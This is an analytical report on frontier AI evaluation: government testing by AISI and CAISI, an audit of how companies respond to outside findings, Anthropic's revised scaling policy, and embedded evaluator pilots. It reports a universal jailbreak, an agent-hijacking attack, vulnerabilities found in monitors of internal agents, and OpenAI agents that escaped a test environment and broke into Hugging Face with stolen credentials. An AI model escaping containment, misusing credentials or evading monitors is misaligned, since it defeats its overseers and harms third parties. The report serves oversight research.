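To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier model similar to the final one, although nobody has established how similar the two must be. ARC Evals had already faced this problem with GPT-4.

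AISI and the companies whose models it tests both have secrets to protect. AISI uses codenames for companies and for individual tests, and restricts which of its staff know about each one. It wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, presumably because a developer could use the logs to train a model to pass. AISI aims to report its findings to the company before the model's release. It doesn't treat a good result as a certificate of safety, because it considers the science too immature.

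### What continued under Trump

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with the UK's AISI. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

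The institute was politically vulnerable because it owed its existence to a Biden executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

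Lutnick kept the testing but told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Apart from the new interest in foreign models, these are largely the dangers that company frameworks cover. CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact with the government.

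CAISI's other purposes became more commercial. In March, NIST (2026) listed focus areas for the center that included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. Two more concerned the security of American systems.

CAISI nevertheless gained access to more companies' models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month if they all came after the first agreements. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements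 allowed testing in classified settings.

The people, methods and access survived the change of administration, at least until mid-2026. The new president disliked the old institute's purpose but kept most of its testing, which he justified on different grounds.

### What stopped

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked the decision to growing national-security concerns. Budd accepted that the government had secrets to protect, but argued that public results help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He gave CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek's models as examples.

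CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but some of its work reaches the public through other organisations. In late October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the centre's name after another change to include "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

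Leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

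The centre's independence is now in doubt as well. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think the move might bring the centre more attention and money.

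### The new federal testing process

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, a week before it was reported that CAISI had to stop publishing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

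Thirty days would be generous by current standards and slightly longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But the order covers only hacking, so it adds nothing to testing for biological weapons. It doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. The administration finalised the voluntary arrangements in August but did not release them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues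 that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But the policy has removed a way for voters and legislators to check companies' claims about their models. AISI works with Britain's intelligence services and still publishes a good deal, so national-security work doesn't seem to require complete secrecy.

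### Small budgets and little influence

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. A government loan added about $5 million a year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has about six to eight times as much money as CAISI, depending on whether the loan is counted. It also has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people.

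The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), so it does not appear to be underfunding the centre deliberately. The request is still only a third of the $84 million a year that IFP, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs for its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A House bill would authorise $20 million and write CAISI's existing role into law, which would make the centre harder for a future administration to abolish.

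The difference in resources may already show in the results. When Transformer compared the two institutes in July 2026, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The evidence is imperfect because companies choose what to put in system cards and some of CAISI's findings are classified.

CAISI's lack of influence is a more serious weakness. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Dangerous-capability evaluations should inform such decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that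 the test results had little effect.

The government therefore had testers, access and power over a release, but did not connect them. AISI cannot block a model either, but it appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Would governments have done this anyway?

Frameworks might deserve some credit for government testing if they made companies willing to share their models. All five companies that have announced testing agreements with the US government have frameworks. But all five are also American or American-owned, and have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Google DeepMind published its framework three months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, yet did not sign one until 2026. Meta and Amazon have frameworks but do not appear in the 2024 or 2026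 announcements.

The frameworks themselves give the institutes little to rely on. Google DeepMind's, OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks all contain loosely worded clauses on outside testing, but only Google DeepMind's clause mentions governments. Any of the three companies could refuse a particular institute without breaking its clause.

There is better evidence that government testing grew out of national-security concern and diplomacy than out of company frameworks. The British taskforce that became AISI predates the first framework. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Only Anthropic had published a framework by then. NIST traced its 2024 agreements with companies to Biden's order and to the companies' earlier promises to the White House, and it tied the 2026 agreements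 to Trump's policies. Neither announcement mentions company frameworks.

The survival of CAISI supports the same conclusion. The Trump administration was hostile to Anthropic, the company most closely associated with frameworks, and removed a director for having worked there. But it kept testing models because it cared about cyberattacks, weapons and China. It was also considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach, which suggests that governments learn from each other as well as from companies.

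Frameworks probably had more influence on how governments interpret their tests. AISI began attaching tests to capability thresholds after governments and companies endorsed the idea at the Seoul summit. Trump's order also uses a threshold, but crossing it leads to a request for early access rather than stronger safeguards. Paul Christiano, who did much of the original thinking behind frameworks, was also CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. Without frameworks, the institutes would probably still exist and test for many of the same dangers, but companies would have fewer written rules for acting on the results.

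### If a company withdraws access

A company could stop sharing unreleased models with AISI or CAISI without breaking British or American law. Trump's order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement, and the voluntary accord he reached with AI companies in September 2026 doesn't change that. If a company did stop, government testers would have only the public version to test, with the same limits as any other outsider, unless the company published the model's weights, as DeepSeek does.

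Withdrawing might still be a bad idea for the company. The American government has shown that it can hold back a model by other means, and officials would probably become more suspicious of a developer that refused them. Companies therefore have a practical reason to cooperate, but how strong it is depends on who is in office and whether they like the company.

European law gives government testing a firmer basis. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check a company's compliance when its documents don't settle the question, or to investigate large-scale risks. The European Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

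The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so the AI Office has had little time to build a record like AISI's. Besides the power to demand a model, it needs people who know how to test it. The AI Office already pays METR for some work, and in a serious case it might have to rely on the same few evaluators that the companies use.

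## Whether companies act on outside findings

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues found little public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations.

### What the audit counted

The team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The team kept the 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. Of these, 179 met the team's predefined criteria for significant risk.

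For each of these 179 findings, the team looked for a response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. The team found no qualifying response to 154 of the findings (86.0%), which leaves 25 that had one.

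Governments did not do much better than companies. The team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings (about 19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The team based its definition of a hazard on the companies' frameworks, so companies can't easily object that the evaluators were worried about the wrong things. Some still could, because xAI's framework may omit a danger that OpenAI recognises, and DeepSeek has no framework.

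### From a report to a verdict

AISI's April 2026 test of GPT-5.5 helps show what counts as a response. The verdict here is based on the audit's definition, and the audit team could code the case differently.

AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI was releasing it to the public anyway, and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from anyone it had not vetted. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many different requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

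This finding would clearly qualify for the 211 because it is adverse and empirical, names a model, and concerns hacking, one of the subjects for which OpenAI's framework has thresholds. It would probably also count as a significant risk, because the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that OpenAI wanted to keep from unvetted users.

OpenAI's response is harder to judge, because its classification could depend on a sentence or two in a system card. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The case would belong among the 25 if OpenAI described a particular new safeguard and credited AISI, but a strict coder could put it among the 154 if OpenAI said only that it had dealt with the issue.

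Neither verdict would show whether the fix worked. AISI could not properly test the final version, so, as Transformer pointed out, the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Under the audit's definition, a company must document a mitigation but need not let the evaluator retest it. Some of the 25 responses may therefore be less effective than they appear.

A 2025 case fits the definition more easily. While examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI publicly credited CAISI and reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The response was specific, public and attributed, although an ordinary security flaw might not be the kind of hazard the audit was meant to find.

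Software flaws are also unusually easy to act on because nobody at the company wants to keep them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 could help with virology experiments at a level above experts. OpenAI couldn't patch that in a day, and legitimate scientists might not want it to. Acting on such a finding means blocking or restricting something that some customers value. Companies are therefore likely to respond more slowly to these findings, which are the main focus of the frameworks.

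### Fixes that leave no trace

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86% without saying so, which means the figure is not the share they ignored. A company might keep quiet about a fix because describing it would help attackers, or because its lawyers don't want to draw attention to the flaw. It might also make a broad improvement that addresses many findings without crediting any of them. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, could have made several published jailbreaks obsolete.

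The audit may have missed other successes. AISI tries to report problems to a company before a model's release, and if the company fixes one promptly, there may be no adverse finding left to publish. Some outside testing produces no independent report. At Google DeepMind, outside experts handed over their data, and company staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

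Some findings in the audit may also have been hard for companies to respond to. A developer can't add a safeguard to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Academics often publish results on models that the developer has already replaced. A company criticised at the end of August 2026 had less than three months to respond before the audit came out.

Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so in a way that met the definition. To have responded to even half of the 179 findings, they would need to have done this for 65 of the 154 that appear unanswered, or 42%. That is possible, particularly for jailbreaks, which companies patch routinely, but it would still leave about half of the significant findings unaddressed.

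Part of the problem may be that there is no settled way to report a flaw in an AI system and get an answer. In software security, researchers routinely report flaws to companies, which have programmes for receiving the reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) recommended that AI developers adopt the same conventions. It found little culture of reporting flaws in AI, few channels for doing so and no legal protection for outside evaluators. A shared system would make responses easier to trace, and auditors could then use a looser definition without guessing.

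No AI company appears to have replied publicly to the audit by early December. A company that had privately fixed many of these problems could easily respond by listing the fixes, but less than three weeks had passed since the audit. For now, the audit is good evidence that companies rarely show they have acted on outside findings, and weaker evidence that they rarely act on them.

### Whether unanswered warnings do harm

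Leicht argued that testing without consequences could be worse than useless. His post is undated, but the newest model it mentions is OpenAI's o1, which suggests late 2024 or early 2025. At that time, he wrote, no jurisdiction required particular test results before a model's release, and voluntary commitments rarely constrained anyone. He added that companies were releasing new models despite publishing fairly worrying results alongside them, that evaluators seldom made recommendations, and that everyone was getting used to inaction.

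Leicht thought this put evaluators in a difficult position. If the results showed serious danger, which he didn't believe, then releasing the models was a scandal and evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop. If the results were only early signs of where the technology was heading, the releases were acceptable, but the alarm was overdone and would give people grounds to discount the next warning. He imagined opponents of regulation pointing out in a future debate that evaluators had worried about o1 too, and nothing bad had happened.

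Leicht accepted that evaluators had gained money, skill and a place in the release process, but suggested that more of this might make things worse. He wanted test results to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. He also wanted each result labelled as being about the present model or the likely abilities of later ones, so that people could check afterwards who had raised false alarms.

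The audit supports Leicht's premise, since most significant findings still had no visible consequence about two years after the post's probable date. But his conclusion is about change over time, which a single percentage for 2023 to 2026 can't show. If companies were learning to ignore evaluators, the response rate for findings of similar seriousness should have fallen from year to year.

Events in 2026 suggest that years of unheeded warnings had not made Anthropic and OpenAI indifferent to frightening results, at least on hacking. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release that spring, and in August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because of its test results. OpenAI was responding to its own tests, though, so its pause is weak evidence on whether companies have learned to ignore outsiders.

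*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone at the campaign group ControlAI that was online by March 2026, goes further than Leicht. According to the essay, outside evaluations had never forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. That is close to what the audit found, with its single case of binding action. The essay also argues that evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. This is too sweeping, since a framework can put the burden on the company if the company has chosen to accept it. Anthropic's framework did so when the company applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the need.

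### Informing people other than the developer

A common reply is that governments can use the findings too. AISI argues that testing helps governments understand new risks, and that repeated tests let them track how abilities and safeguards change and adjust their policies. These benefits don't depend on stopping a release. For example, if a model can help criminals break into hospital networks, the health service can strengthen its defences whether or not the developer acts.

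The 40 findings with some policy uptake support this reply, and the true number may be higher, because an official who is convinced by twenty reports that AI needs regulation may never cite any of them. Several readers of the ControlAI essay made a related point. One argued that evaluators' work had been instrumental in passing laws such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53, and another that legislators find it easier to require testing if competent testers already exist. The first reader compared this with American drug regulation, where Congress built on earlier laws when it strengthened the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962 after public outcry over a drug disaster.

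Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that findings are enough on their own to prompt action. In an exchange reproduced in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she says that people know too little about frontier AI to see what findings imply, so the findings need "recommendations and policies and enforcement attached". Jim Babcock answers that experts also use evaluations to keep track of what is happening. Both may be right, because good information is valuable to a government that is already paying attention but doesn't give it a way to act.

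### Powers that other inspectors have

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Belfer Center audit compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. There is an American example of each mechanism.

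| Mechanism | An example from another industry | Outside evaluation of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at commercial power plants | Usually the developer decides |
| Response | The transport secretary must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days | Companies have no general duty to answer |
| Remediation | The FDA can order a company to recall dangerous food | Evaluators can only recommend a fix |
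| Verification | Nuclear inspectors check that a plant has corrected its faults | The developer decides whether to provide the corrected model |
| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes the case | The evaluator may get to test the next model |

In several of these industries, companies need outside approval to do business. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it or run a nuclear plant without a licence from the nuclear regulator, and a listed company must have an independent auditor check its annual accounts.

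The NTSB is probably the closest model for organisations like METR. It investigates accidents but can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The transport secretary does, however, have to give reasons for rejecting one. A similar rule for AI would place little burden on companies and would settle much of the uncertainty in the audit, because outsiders could tell a private fix from a decision to do nothing.

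Researchers have proposed procedures for responding to outside findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers publish a response to each assessment, with a timeline and a person responsible for each action. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the company document and justify its corrections. The verifier would then retest the system, a step that AISI missed with GPT-5.5, and check that the corrections had not broken anything else.

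The law has moved more slowly. The audits that Illinois requires will start in 2028 and will check whether a company follows its own framework, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require licensed auditors to judge whether the company's measures adequately address catastrophic risks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Another bill that July would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports. Congress has not enacted either bill. Under new enforcement powers, the European Commission can already ask a developer to add safeguards to a model or withdraw it.

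For outsiders at least, influence on company decisions is therefore the least developed part of evaluation capacity. Frameworks have helped a company's own testers more, because they set out what its leaders should do when an internal test result reaches a threshold. An outside finding has the same effect only if the company itself decides that the finding bears on a threshold.

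## What survived when commitments were loosened in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its framework. Testing by outside evaluators grew over the rest of the year, and by December they had worked inside Anthropic and were starting to do so at OpenAI. This is rough evidence that Anthropic's testing did not depend on the promise. However, OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the alarm that followed could explain much of the growth.

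### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections, which implied that it would pause alone if it had to. GovAI pointed out that the promise always had an exception, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people took the promise as binding anyway, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

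Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that these teams could not misuse or steal it, which would probably require security that can stop state-backed thieves. On its own, Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

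Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and no competitor is about to build a "highly capable" model. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will then wait until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

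Anthropic had roughly that situation in mind when it changed the policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The other reason, which Karnofsky gave, was that the burden of crossing a threshold had put pressure on the company to deny it had done so.

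GovAI's main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously in a way that a report where it admits the danger and justifies the release would not. GovAI also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. It was still fairly positive about the change overall, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

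The rules on testing changed much less. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. The report must include test results and explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. This roughly matches the previous policy's six-month schedule. Anthropic said it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, but it had already stopped relying on fixed tests in October 2024.

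The new policy also introduced a roadmap of public but nonbinding safety goals and a procedure for outside review of risk reports. An outside reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report, has 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold and picks the reviewer.

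Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate there. Ordinary friendships are allowed, so the rule only partly addresses complaints about METR's social ties. GovAI thought Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". It suggested the company could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have protected capacity more directly than anything in the policy.

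Anthropic has kept revising the policy. By August it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, and its rules on redactions and on reviewing risk reports, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

### Testing before the alarm

The five months between the new policy and the news about Hugging Face provide the clearest evidence of whether testing survived the loosened commitments. METR was busy throughout that period.

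METR ran the joint exercise for its first risk report on several companies from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic loosened its policy eight days after the exercise began but didn't pull out. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic must have agreed to this under the old policy, which had promised only to seek input from outside experts. METR ran another exercise from August to October.

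METR's *Updates* also lists several pieces of work that spring on Anthropic alone. On 12 March METR published a review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Two weeks later METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

On 8 May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's first risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages left out of the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. The new policy did not require any of this, because Anthropic judged that even its next model, Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

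The practice predated the new policy. METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, four months earlier. Version 3 made the reports regular, and Anthropic kept inviting METR to read them.

Testing by Anthropic's own staff is harder to track. Anthropic did not repeat its biology trial with human participants for Opus 4.7, which is one sign that this testing shrank. But the cost of such trials is a likelier explanation than the loosened commitments, because OpenAI had also stopped reporting them without dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic kept testing for hacking even though version 3 sets no threshold for it.

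All this suggests the capacity did not depend on the promise to pause. But the challenge to it was mild, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause while keeping its commitment to test. A company that abandoned its testing rules would provide a much harder trial. California's SB 53 had also been in force since January, so Anthropic needed some testers regardless of its own policy. And some of this work was probably planned before February.

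### The summer's incident and the autumn's promises

In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to control the speed of AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outsiders. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes external audits.

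The incident changed the argument about when outsiders should test. Until recently, they often received the final model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depended on company procedures that an evaluator can't examine with only the model, such as whether monitors covered every agent and what staff did when one behaved strangely.

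METR had already argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their release, and its joint exercise in February and March 2026 had looked at agents inside companies. Evaluators therefore had the argument and a method before the break-in, but only the break-in led chief executives to promise them the access.

Few of those involved credited safety frameworks with the change. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It cites "rapidly escalating AI capabilities and risks" as what needed evaluating and does not mention frameworks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces the shift to the company leaders' September call. OpenAI presented its own programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to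 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

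METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, one on the old terms and one on the new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the old terms and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

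METR had the full report and a great deal of other internal data when it reviewed the section on automated AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Alongside this review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

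The deeper access probably improved METR's judgement, but it certainly made that judgement harder for readers to check. This is likely to happen whenever evaluators get close to a company's research, because the most useful evidence about how fast AI is improving is also valuable to competitors. Much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it. Outsiders who would have interpreted it differently can't object, because they haven't seen it.

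The study still led some people in the field to call for new regulation of companies that use AI to build more powerful AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The OpenAI pilots

OpenAI set out its plans for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that it listed four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

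METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample versions of the model saved during training, and it sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. In a similar three-week test earlier, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities.

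Apollo and Transluce have published more of their conditions, which can be set beside those METR has at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
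| What the company can keep out of print | Non-public information | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Can evaluators explain how this affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

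The payment arrangements differ as well. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and desk space. METR also has a policy of refusing payment, but Apollo does not. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

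### How the terms compare with what evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter set five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and companies should not punish them for unwelcome findings. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

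OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations to Anthropic's one. Transluce will also send its complete findings directly to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, which is close to what the Forum wanted. But OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes beyond what the Forum would accept, which is temporary redactions to protect specific interests, such as trade secrets or customers' data. The ban covers the whole category of models that outsiders know least about.

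OpenAI falls furthest short on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

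OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but thought it had plainly not kept Altman's promise.

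In its September principles, Apollo proposed building each evaluation around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. Its pilot follows this design and is testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of this work an essential part of the agreement.

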